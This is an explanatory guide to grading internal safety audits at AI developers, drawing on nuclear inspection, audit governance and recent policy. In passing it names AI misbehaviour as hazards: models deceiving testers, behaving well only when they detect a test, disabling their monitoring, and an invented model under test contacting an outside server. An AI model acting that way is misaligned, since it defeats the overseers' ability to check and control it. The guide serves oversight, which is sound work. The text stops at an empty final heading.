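# How to grade internal safety audits at AI developers: checks performed, analysis and corrective action

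## What an internal safety audit is and what it should produce

An internal safety audit is an examination of a company's safety controls by staff or contractors who do not run those controls and who report to the board of directors. Banks, listed companies and public bodies have long employed internal auditors. AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable AI models, have come to the practice late. A European code called for something like it in 2025, and six technology companies promised it at the White House in September 2026. After each audit, a person or body called the assessor must judge how good the audit was. The assessor may be a board committee, an external auditor or a regulator.

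One item from a hypothetical audit shows what an assessor should look for. The developer requires managers to review access to unreleased model weights each quarter. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A weak audit records only "Second-quarter access review completed 28 June. Compliant." This is true, because the managers met that day and signed the list they were given. But an assessor can learn from it only that a review took place, not who can reach the weights.

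A better auditor compares the signed list with the permissions on the storage system. The list has 41 names, but 47 accounts have access. The auditor then writes the following record.

| Step | What it is | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Check | One item of the audit that the auditor carried out and recorded, whatever it showed | The auditor compared the signed list with the storage system's permissions. |
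| Finding | A recorded gap between what the audit's criteria require and what the auditor saw | Six accounts can read the weights, and no manager reviewed them. |
| Cause analysis | The work of establishing why the finding arose, beyond restating it | The list comes from the personnel database, which covers employees only. The six accounts belong to automated jobs. Reviews of two other storage systems rely on the same database. |
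| Corrective action | A change meant to remove the cause, as distinct from repairing the single instance | Engineers now build the list from the permissions of all three systems. |
| Effectiveness review | A later test of whether the corrective action stopped the problem | Two quarters later the auditor opened an unapproved account on each system before the review. The managers caught all three. |

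In a summary for the board, each audit counts as one completed check. They differ in the steps from the check to the effectiveness review, and any of those steps can fail. If the cause analysis had said "the review was incomplete", it would only have repeated the finding. If the engineers had deleted the six accounts without changing the list, the next automated job would have added a seventh. The remark about the two other systems also matters because it addresses what auditors call the extent of condition, meaning the other places where the same fault exists or could exist. Closure, the log entry that declares a finding dealt with, looks the same in all of these cases.

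### Internal audit in corporate governance

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) distinguishes a loose sense of "internal audit" from a technical one. Loosely, the term covers any audit that an organisation's own people perform. In corporate governance, it means a standing function, usually a team, that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. The team is independent of senior management. Its head, often called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board, typically through its audit committee.

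The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, places internal audit in its three lines model. The first line delivers the product and is responsible for managing the risks that come with it. The second line supports the first with expertise, monitors it and challenges it. Internal audit, the third line, stays out of core operations and gives the board independent assurance about them. In the invented example, the research managers who grant access to the weights would belong to the first line, and the security staff who designed the quarterly review would belong to the second. If those security staff also audited the review, they would be assessing their own design.

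Internal audit reports to the board because the information directors get from executives may be unreliable. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but those who are not executives work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think the board would like to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account, for example by reporting a flaw in the method behind it. Schuett acknowledges that the three lines model has critics but notes that most listed companies have adopted it.

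An internal safety audit examines the company, whereas most of the safety work that AI developers publish examines their models. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit security holes. In red-teaming, people attack a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. An internal auditor checks how staff chose the evaluations, whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, and whether those people followed the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. An external auditor can check the same things. A company may even hire an outside firm to supply its whole internal audit team, which remains the company's third line as long as it answers to the board.

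### The case for it at AI developers, and the objections

Schuett argues that developers need the function in the technical sense. He expects three benefits, the largest being that auditors could spot ineffective risk management. His example is model evaluations, whose results may mislead for four reasons. The developer may never test for some capabilities. A model may behave differently in use than in a laboratory test. The people who run the tests often built the model and have reason to play down a worrying result. And most tests record what a model does but not why, an approach that would fail badly with a model that could deceive its testers. An auditor could examine how the developer picks its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

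The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks. The frameworks Schuett examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contained commitments to pause if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. (Anthropic has since dropped its pledge in that form.) A pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the measures suffice, and staff may come to treat the assessment as a formality. Auditors could check whether this is happening by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents.

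Schuett says internal audit could also give boards information that does not come from the executives whose plans are at issue. Boards at several developers need this because they have a say in high-stakes safety decisions. He cites the 2023 dispute at OpenAI, when directors who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them dismissed him and then had to resign. He adds that nobody can tell what an audit function would have changed. He also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, because it is more independent than a line manager and, unlike the press, can keep dangerous technical details inside the company. He concedes that internal auditors do not usually do this.

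Schuett also describes drawbacks to internal audits. Auditors take up senior researchers' time and can delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks it plausible that an audit would have found flaws in some of the methods and that repeating the assessment would have added weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be in society's interest and possibly the company's. Capture is a harder problem, because an audit team that is independent on paper may still bend to informal pressure from senior management. He proposes having external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards alongside the team. In addition, few candidates know both AI and auditing, and there is no settled method for auditing an AI developer's safety work.

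Schuett thinks none of these defeats the proposal, but his evidence is indirect. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be partly because well-run companies pay for good auditors. Using public information up to 2024, he found no AI developer that appeared to have an internal audit function, so he had no case from the industry to study. In a footnote, he mentions an old worry that an organisation may gain more legitimacy from being seen to undergo external audits than from anything the auditors do, and he thinks the same could hold for internal audit. This is the article's most useful point for an assessor, because a company that wanted only the appearance of an audit would produce something like the one-line entry of 28 June.

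### Three levels of audit

Schuett left open how a developer would set up internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question and sorts the possible audits by what they examine.

A model-level audit checks whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour, and whether the classifiers that should block harmful output do so under attack. It produces the most direct evidence, but that evidence goes out of date the fastest because new ways of attacking models keep appearing. It is also the most expensive kind of audit, needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and offers no protection if somebody steals the weights.

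A system-level audit covers the technology and teams around the model, including access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. The quarterly access review is one example. Much of the method comes from ordinary IT and security auditing, and the results stay valid for longer. This kind of audit can show whether staff would notice a successful attack on the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

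A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have and what power they have to stop a release. It costs the least of the three and its results last longest, but it can miss what happens in the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched before its 2017 data breach. They conclude that combining all three levels gives a developer the most durable assurance but costs the most in total.

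They favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists for particular audits, because this arrangement gives the developer the most room to adapt as models grow more capable and assurance needs change. They treat annual audits of high-risk areas as the professional baseline but doubt that this is enough for AI. Major models come out roughly every 110 days by the figure they cite, so three or more could appear between annual audits. They would therefore add more frequent audits after serious incidents, rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks.

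In December 2025, they saw little evidence that assurance at developers went beyond security certificates and evaluations of particular models and safeguards to cover company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Their audit design would cover these areas too. It is built around four questions (which risks, which staff, how often, with what access), but none of them addresses what happens after a finding. A company could answer all four well and still mark findings as closed without fixing the problems.

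### Who now asks for it

In the European Union, the request comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from such models. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must define, allocate and document who assesses its processes for identifying, reducing and monitoring that risk, and that the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The signatory may choose how to staff and organise the work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must clearly assign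 oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. These roles closely match the three lines under a board: the board provides oversight, risk owners are the first line, those who monitor risk are the second, and those who give assurance are the third.

In the United States, internal safety audits rest on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, and *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the wording. The first layer is internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment. The second is an internal team that each company must empower to ensure that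 controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended, and that any issues are remediated". The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth is an independent board committee, which receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and which must itself ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The National Law Review noted that the accord has no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, sets no qualifications or methods for the external auditors and does not require anyone to publish their reports.

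The clause on the internal team can also be read in two ways. In the National Law Review's reading, the team determines whether controls work and whether others are remedying the problems. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), says the team's job is to make sure that controls operate properly "and to fix any issues". The difference matters to an assessor because a team that fixes what it finds has joined the first or second line, and is testing its own work when it later tests the repair.

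Deadlines followed on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by the same day a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The agreement to form a team suggests that at least some of the six companies did not yet have one, although the statement as CNA reported it does not single out any company. The team is due a month before the standards it would check against, which raises the question of who writes them. The White House also said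 the purpose of the team and the auditor was to "monitor model safety", a task that the accord had placed in its first layer, with the people who run the controls.

### A model from nuclear inspection

Neither the Code nor the accord includes a method for telling a good audit from a poor one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has worked on a similar problem for decades. Its inspection procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)*, in the version that took effect on 1 September 2026, tells inspectors how to judge whether a plant's operator finds and fixes its own problems. Inspectors follow up at least seven selected issues a year, look for trends every six months and send in a team every three years, concentrating on results and the issues that carry the most risk. They assess the operator in three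 categories. Identification covers whether staff report even minor problems and whether the operator missed chances to notice what the inspectors later found. Evaluation covers whether the operator ranked each problem by significance and traced its causes and extent. Corrective action covers whether the completed fix resolved the original problem and, for the most serious problems, whether the operator later tested that it had worked. An appendix applies similar criteria to the operator's own audits, and one warning sign it lists is an audit whose results do not match what the inspectors saw. Under the accord, no assessor of an AI developer's audit has legal powers like the NRC's, but the three categories are useful without them. In the invented record, the auditor's comparison of 41 names with 47 accounts falls under identification, the faulty personnel list under evaluation, and the rebuilt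 list and the three test accounts under corrective action.

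## Who sets the checklist, and how to test it

In the two invented audits of access to the model weights, both auditors answered the question on their checklist correctly, but they reached different results because the questions differed. One question was whether managers had completed the quarterly review, and the other was whether the list they signed matched the accounts with access.

An assessor therefore starts with the checklist, the written criteria that an auditor works from. An auditor can still record a concern that no item covers, but the developer can reply that it broke no requirement, and then nobody has to fix anything. Forty items without a failure may mean that all forty controls work, or that whoever chose the items left out the ones that would have failed.

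### Five possible authors

At most AI developers, the audit criteria begin with the developer's own safety framework. A developer's staff know its models better than any outsider does, so they can write criteria that fit its systems. But an auditor who works only from the framework will miss whatever it leaves out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protections. Eight had conditions for halting development. At the other four companies, an auditor using only the framework could not have written a finding about a failure to halt. The frameworks also covered different hazards. Google DeepMind's covered misalignment, roughly a model's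 pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

Vague wording can have the same effect as a gap in the checklist. Amazon's framework promised that once a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". An auditor with only that sentence to go on could hardly fail the team, because almost any safeguard could be called appropriate.

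An internal auditor can start instead from the company's risk assessment, its list of what could go wrong and how badly, and write checklist items for each hazard. The audit can then cover hazards that the framework omits. But the auditor still works inside the company. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024), a short review of workplace safety auditing in New Zealand, cites several studies in which internal politics and other pressures influenced the design of a company's own audits. The risk assessment may also have gaps, especially if the people who wrote it also run the controls.

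A legislature or regulator can set criteria that apply to every company and that a developer cannot relax when they become inconvenient. But lawmakers seldom know the technology well enough to specify tests, and statutes are slow to change. Lawmakers may settle for requiring each company to have a policy on each subject, which leaves developers to decide what those policies require.

Criteria from a standards body make companies easier to compare and draw on more experience than one company has, but they may not fit any particular company well. New Zealand has no mandatory standard for workplace safety audits, so auditors there use generic ones such as the international standard ISO 45001. Wassenaar cites earlier research that generic criteria may not measure what they should if they don't match an organisation's risks, and that they can lead to corrective actions that miss the actual problem.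 She also reports that New Zealand's rate of deaths at work is about twice Australia's and seven times the United Kingdom's. But she says the link between the directors' duty to verify safety and the deaths needs further research, so the figures cannot show that poor checklists cause deaths. In AI, the companies themselves may end up setting the standards. The National Law Review notes that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

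An external auditor brings methods from other clients and has no part in running the controls. The accord calls for one at each company, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, notes that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, performs its tests and issues a favourable report. If major risks lie outside the scope, customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls it is testing. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work.

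Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. The National Law Review, a legal publication, found the same omissions in the accord, so her word is not the only evidence of the gap. Her remedy, accreditation, can show that a firm is competent, but an accredited firm can still agree to a checklist that leaves out the main hazards.

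### Public and private auditors in other industries

Other high-risk industries have had longer to decide who should write audit criteria and who should apply them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and nuclear cybersecurity. It divides an audit into three tasks that different people can do: developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it.

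Auditors chosen by the company they audit can adjust their capacity quickly, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want to be chosen again. Public bodies face public scrutiny instead, and their resources are less flexible. Across the nine regimes, public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks to outsiders were severe and uncertain, a company's claims were costly to verify, the information was sensitive, and a few companies held most of the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies, private auditors and the companies' own staff all help develop the audits. Public bodies and company staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

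Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI, particularly evaluations that need access to a model's internals. They think private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient at governance and security audits. Most of a developer's internal audit would fall into those two categories.

Stein and colleagues compare who does what in each arrangement, but they do not measure which arrangement catches more problems. They assume that a regime works when its auditors' characteristics suit the industry. Their account of lenient auditors is an idealised type from earlier research on auditing. It gives an assessor a reason to ask who chose the external auditor and who agreed the scope, but it does not show that any particular auditor was lenient with a client.

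### Shared authorship at nuclear plants

In US nuclear regulation, the government sets the subjects that a plant's quality assurance programme must cover, and the company writes the detail. Through this programme, a plant makes sure that its safety equipment and work are sound. The federal criteria for it are in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Criterion II, in a copy of the regulations hosted by CustomsMobile, requires an applicant for a licence to establish its own programme, document it in written policies, procedures or instructions, and follow these throughout the plant's life. Regulators also use the criteria to judge whether the company's programme is adequate.

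The NRC's reply to a 2018 request for an interpretation quotes Criterion XVIII, which governs audits. A plant must carry out planned, periodic audits to verify compliance with every aspect of the programme and "to determine the effectiveness of the program". The auditors must have suitable training, work from written procedures or checklists, and have no direct responsibilities in the areas they audit. Managers responsible for the audited area must review the documented results. The plant must also take follow-up action, "including reaudit of deficient areas", where indicated.

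A checklist that covers only whether staff followed the programme would not test whether the programme is effective. This matters for AI developers too, since their staff can follow a poor framework exactly.

Under inspection procedure 71152, the NRC then expects a plant's audits to follow the plant's own quality assurance plan and the industry standards that the plan commits to. It also expects the audits to identify problems in the part of Appendix B that they address, so a plant cannot satisfy inspectors merely by following its plan if the audits never find any. The agency cites companies whose audits fall short. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)*, a list of inspection reports with citations under Criterion XVIII, includes a 2023 report on Global Nuclear Fuel – Americas, which makes nuclear fuel.

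Under this arrangement, the people who know the plant write the procedures but don't decide what the procedures must achieve. It depends on a regulator that can judge the programme, enter the plant and compare the audit with what its own inspectors see.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has adopted part of this arrangement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315). The Act's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use of their models. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. According to Davis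 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

The legislature chose the ten subjects, the developer decides what to promise on each, and the auditor chooses the tests, which must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of that kind, but in frontier AI safety the phrase leaves the auditor a lot of discretion.

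The developer also chooses the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the Act's provisions on frameworks and audits do not require the state to approve either the auditor or the framework. These provisions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not the one Stein and colleagues describe, which is that the auditor wants to be hired again the next year.

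Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The Act's text partly supports this, because the auditor's report must contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. But the first thing the auditor must report is whether the developer "substantially complied", and the Act does not limit how high a capability threshold may be. A developer could set a threshold that no model will reach for years, describe it accurately and comply.

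The Act requires the external auditor to explain the method and the kind of information reviewed, describe material deviations and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An assessor can compare these with the internal auditor's checklist and ask why the checklist omits any control the external auditor tested.

California's SB 813 concerns the people who do the assessing, and its drafts differ on who should set the criteria. The March 2025 version, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. A later draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created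 a state commission to write the assessment criteria and set procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration.

The governor approved the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency that takes effect on 1 January. It provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models and systems. When the bill passed, McNerney's office said the legislation would set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and that working groups would help identify safety standards.

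On that description, California will set conditions for verifiers but will not require developers to use one, whereas Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer pick the auditor. The two laws could complement each other if developers hired verifiers who meet California's conditions for their Illinois audits. An assessor would still have to read the checklist, because even a competent and independent verifier may be using the developer's own criteria.

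### When a developer rewrites its criteria

A developer that writes its own criteria can also change them. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, usually for the good reason that developers learn more about the risks and improve their tests, but an update can also change what counts as a failure.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, which METR examined in December 2025, set conditions for halting development if dangerous capabilities emerged before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

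Suppose Anthropic continued to develop a model with inadequate safeguards while a competitor was close behind. An auditor working from the earlier pledge would record a finding. Under the new policy, as Semafor describes it, the same decision would be permissible, and the auditor would first have to establish how large Anthropic's lead was, which is hard to check because it depends on models that other companies have not released.

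The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one company may do little good if others carry on, because the company loses its lead and the most capable models then come from developers that may have weaker safeguards. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is also a poor criterion for an audit. The argument against the condition is that a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and it has a lot to lose because of competition. If every developer may continue whenever a rival is close, none of them has to stop.

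An assessor can compare the two versions without deciding who is right, and list the facts that would have failed the old criteria and now pass. The board can then see how much of an improvement in audit results came from better controls and how much came from the changed criteria. The Illinois Act will help from 2028, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The NRC's inspection procedure already lists revised engineering or operational acceptance criteria as a possible sign that a plant has come to accept a long-standing defect.

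### A test of coverage

An assessor can test a checklist using its edit history, the developer's risk assessment and a list of past incidents. For example, a hypothetical developer has 12 hazards in its risk assessment and 40 items on its checklist. Its internal auditor completed all 40 items last year and reported no failures.

Before using the risk assessment, the assessor should check whether it is complete. The assessor can compare it with METR's table of the threats that each framework covers and with the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that evades its developer's control. In this example, the assessor is satisfied with the 12 hazards.

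The assessor then matches each item to the hazard it bears on most. Next, the assessor separates items that check whether a document exists from items that test whether a control works. For example, "The weights access policy is less than a year old" is a document item, while "Managers notice an unapproved account that the auditor has opened" tests a control. The assessor sorts items by what they test, whatever type of evidence they use. An auditor who compares the date of an incident with the date of the report to the authorities uses only documents, but is testing whether the reporting procedure works.

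| Hazard in the invented risk assessment | Items on documents | Items on function |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the weights | 6 | 3 |
| An employee copies the weights | 4 | 1 |
| A user gets help with a biological weapon | 6 | 2 |
| A user gets help with a cyberattack | 5 | 2 |
| An update weakens the model's safeguards | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluations understate what a model can do | 3 | 0 |
| Executives approve a release without seeing the test results | 3 | 0 |
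| Staff report a serious incident too late | 2 | 0 |
| A model under test reaches outside systems | 0 | 0 |
| A model behaves well only when it detects a test | 0 | 0 |
| A model in internal use disables its monitoring | 0 | 0 |
| A contractor's systems expose an unreleased model | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 9 |

The auditor reported no failures across 40 items, but the table shows gaps in what those items covered. Four hazards have no item at all, and for three more the auditor looked only at documents, a practice that has let audits in other industries miss serious problems. Only five of the 12 hazards have even one item that checks whether a control works. These counts give every hazard equal weight, so the assessor should also look at which ones are missing. Three of the four concern the model's own behaviour. This might happen if the auditor had adapted a checklist from ordinary IT security,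 where the software does not try to get round its controls.

Some items that remain on the list can never produce a finding. To detect them, the assessor writes down a result that would fail each item. If nobody can think of one, the item does not count as coverage. For example, a minute's thought would satisfy "Staff consider whether further testing is appropriate". Items that check how a control functions can have the same defect. The only one for safeguards after an update reads "The team repeats its attacks on the filters and records the results", which the team passes even if every attack succeeds. If the assessor finds seven items that cannot fail, six on documents and this one, then 33 items that can fail remain, and only four hazards have a real test of a control.

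The edit history shows who changed a checklist item and when. One item on theft of the weights now reads "The data transfer policy is current". Until the previous year, it required a tester to try to move a dummy file out of the secure network. The head of infrastructure, whose team runs that network, replaced the item five weeks after the network failed the test. The item now checks a document instead of whether the protection works, and its result changed from a fail to a pass. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the test disrupting other work. The assessor should ask for the explanation, find out who approved the change, and check whether anybody repaired the network.

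Lastly, the assessor looks for the checklist items added in response to each of the developer's past incidents. The NRC's own procedure makes such additions easy to trace. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC set up a task force to identify lessons, and in September 2003 it revised the procedure to strengthen routine reviews and add regular reviews of long-standing problems. The current version still marks the resulting passages with the code C1, which refers to an entry in the revision history that gives the date and reason. Under one marked passage, inspectors are to look back at least five years for a subset of issues, such as boric acid accumulation.

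The invented developer had five incidents in two years, and three of them led to new checklist items. In one of the other two, a model under test contacted an outside server. The engineers blocked the connection and closed the case. The checklist still has no item for this hazard, so the next audit would not reveal whether the block works or whether other test environments allow such connections. New items can also come from incidents elsewhere. The NRC expects a plant to collect problems from other facilities and enter them in its own programme if they could apply there, and an AI developer can do the same with the incidents its competitors disclose.

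The result should go back to whoever controls the checklist, with a request to add items for the four hazards that have none. Until those items are added, the audit report should list the four hazards as outside its scope, so that the board does not read "no findings" as a good result for them.

### Criteria that age

One objection to a fixed checklist is that it soon becomes obsolete in AI, because a list written for one model may miss what the next can do. The National Law Review similarly warns that regulations prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, and suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may remain useful for considerably longer.

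A checklist can follow the same advice by stating outcomes. An item such as "Three specialists using current methods for 40 hours obtain no usable instructions for a biological weapon" can stay on the list for years while the methods change. By contrast, "The filter blocks the 300 prompts on the March list" goes out of date when attackers find a new method, and engineers can tune the filter to those 300 prompts. However, the results of outcome tests depend on the specialists' skill and are harder to compare from year to year. Each outcome also needs a measure, because one as broad as "safeguards are effective" cannot fail. Someone other than the team that runs the control should choose the test methods.

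Each checklist item can also have a review date. The Illinois Act requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year, which is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Desai describes a new joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC that includes quarterly retesting of AI agents. A developer could also require a review after any serious incident or before the release of a new model.

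Frequent revision again creates the risk that someone will remove a failure from the results by rewriting the item that detects it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the old item in force until the auditor has run both versions once on the same system. If the control fails the old item and passes the new one, the auditor reports the difference to the board before anyone deletes the old item. A strict standard can still change regularly. Between 2001 and 2015, the NRC revised procedure 71152 at least 13 times and recorded what it changed each time.

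## Obtaining the records and choosing what to trace

After examining the checklist, the assessor needs to see how the auditor used it. A board summary doesn't give enough detail, so the assessor has to read the audit reports and their working records, then trace some of the findings to the systems they concern. Some companies will object to showing the reports, and a US regulator accepted that objection for many years.

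### Whether the assessor should read the reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to audit their own quality systems. For a long time, its investigators did not read the audit reports in routine inspections. They could ask a senior manager to certify in writing that the company had done the audits and taken any corrective action required. The FDA explained in a compliance policy guide, CPG 130.300, that it wanted companies' audits to be candid and meaningful. It made exceptions to the policy, for example for litigation.

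The argument depends on auditors writing less candidly when they expect a regulator to read their work. An auditor who would otherwise write "The alarm has failed four times since March" might instead write "There are opportunities to improve alarm reliability", or just tell the manager in person. The company then has no clear record of the problem, and the regulator learns very little from the report.

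The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, removed the protection. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, which contains no such exemption. The FDA also reasoned that manufacturers already showed these reports to other regulators and outside auditors. A more general argument for access is that a certificate shows only that an audit took place, so a manager could truthfully certify an audit that was as empty as the "Compliant" entry of 28 June in the invented access review.

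The change may be smaller in practice than on paper. When the regulation took effect, the FDA's website still carried CPG 130.300, an agency policy that conflicted with the new rule. An FDA official has also said that investigators need a reason to ask for the reports, so a company that gives them none may notice little difference.

The regulation is too recent for anyone to know whether companies now write less. Counting findings before and after February 2026 would not answer the question, because a fall could mean either that auditors had become more guarded or that controls had improved. A more useful test would compare the reports with faults that investigators found independently.

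For AI developers, the case for access to audit records is stronger than the case against, because nobody can grade an audit from a certificate. Access could still make auditors less candid, and how much depends on who reads the records. An auditor has much more reason to soften the wording for a regulator that can impose penalties than for a board committee, which is part of the company, cannot fine it, and receives the internal auditors' reports anyway under the White House accord.

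An assessor can reduce the problem by grading how the developer responds to findings, without marking it down for having many. The NRC's criteria similarly credit a plant for reporting even minor problems. An auditor then gains little by leaving a problem out, if the assessor also examines the systems independently and might find it.

### What to request

Before a team inspection, NRC inspectors can ask a plant for lists of the problem reports, work orders and evaluations it has issued since the last such inspection, and for files on particular issues. An assessor of an AI developer should also start with complete lists and choose the files from them, so that the developer doesn't select the sample.

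| Record to request | What the assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Audit plan, including earlier versions | Which audits the developer scheduled, postponed or dropped |
| Raw findings, meaning the auditor's notes and first drafts | Whether any finding disappeared or became milder before the final report |
| Action tracker with its change history | Who altered a finding's severity, owner or due date, and when |
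| Deferrals | Who agreed to leave a problem in place, for how long, and with what temporary protection |
| Closure evidence | What the owner relied on when declaring the finding dealt with |
| Incident log | Which problems did damage or came close to it, whether or not an auditor had noticed them |

The records should agree with each other. Suppose the invented developer's auditors wrote down 71 findings over three years, but the action tracker lists only 60 closed findings and eight open ones. The auditor may have merged the three missing findings with others as duplicates, or a manager may have persuaded the auditor to drop them. An assessor who asked only for the tracker would not know that any findings were missing.

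Some problems are recorded in other systems. The NRC lets its inspectors look at databases that a plant's corporate office keeps separately, and at issues that employees raised through confidential channels. An AI developer's security team may have its own bug tracker, and its evaluation team may list known faults in a shared document that no auditor has opened. Confidential reports need careful handling because they can identify the person who made them. NRC inspectors discuss these reports only with staff who already have access to them, and can exclude others from part of the closing meeting.

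### Access to secret material

Some of these records would be dangerous if they leaked. A finding about a model's safeguards may include the exact prompts that got past them, and one about the secure network may describe a vulnerability that engineers have not yet fixed. Gomez and colleagues propose protecting such material with tiered access, clean rooms and time limits on access.

Under tiered access, what people see depends on their role. A board committee might learn that testers got past the filter on biological weapons, how serious this was and whether the finding is still open. One vetted specialist would read the prompts the testers used. The weakness is that a developer could place an embarrassing finding in the most restricted tier. The assessor should therefore receive a number and a one-line description for every finding, and be able to challenge its tier.

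A clean room is a controlled room or isolated computer where the assessor can read material but cannot take copies away. It suits network diagrams and details of open vulnerabilities. Work there is slow, and the staff who run it may be able to see which files the assessor opens. The two sides need to agree beforehand on who may check the assessor's notes on the way out and what may be removed from them, because otherwise the developer could delete criticism along with secrets.

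Time-limited access reduces the harm if somebody later steals the assessor's login. But the assessor may need to return months later to check whether a repair has lasted, so the agreement should allow for a second visit. The assessor can also keep a cryptographic hash of each important file, which is a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits the file. On the second visit, the assessor can use the hashes to confirm that the files haven't changed, without having kept copies.

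If a developer refuses to show a file that the assessor has selected, the assessor should report the finding as untested and not accept a substitute, because the refused file may be the one that would have shown a failure.

### How the NRC selects issues

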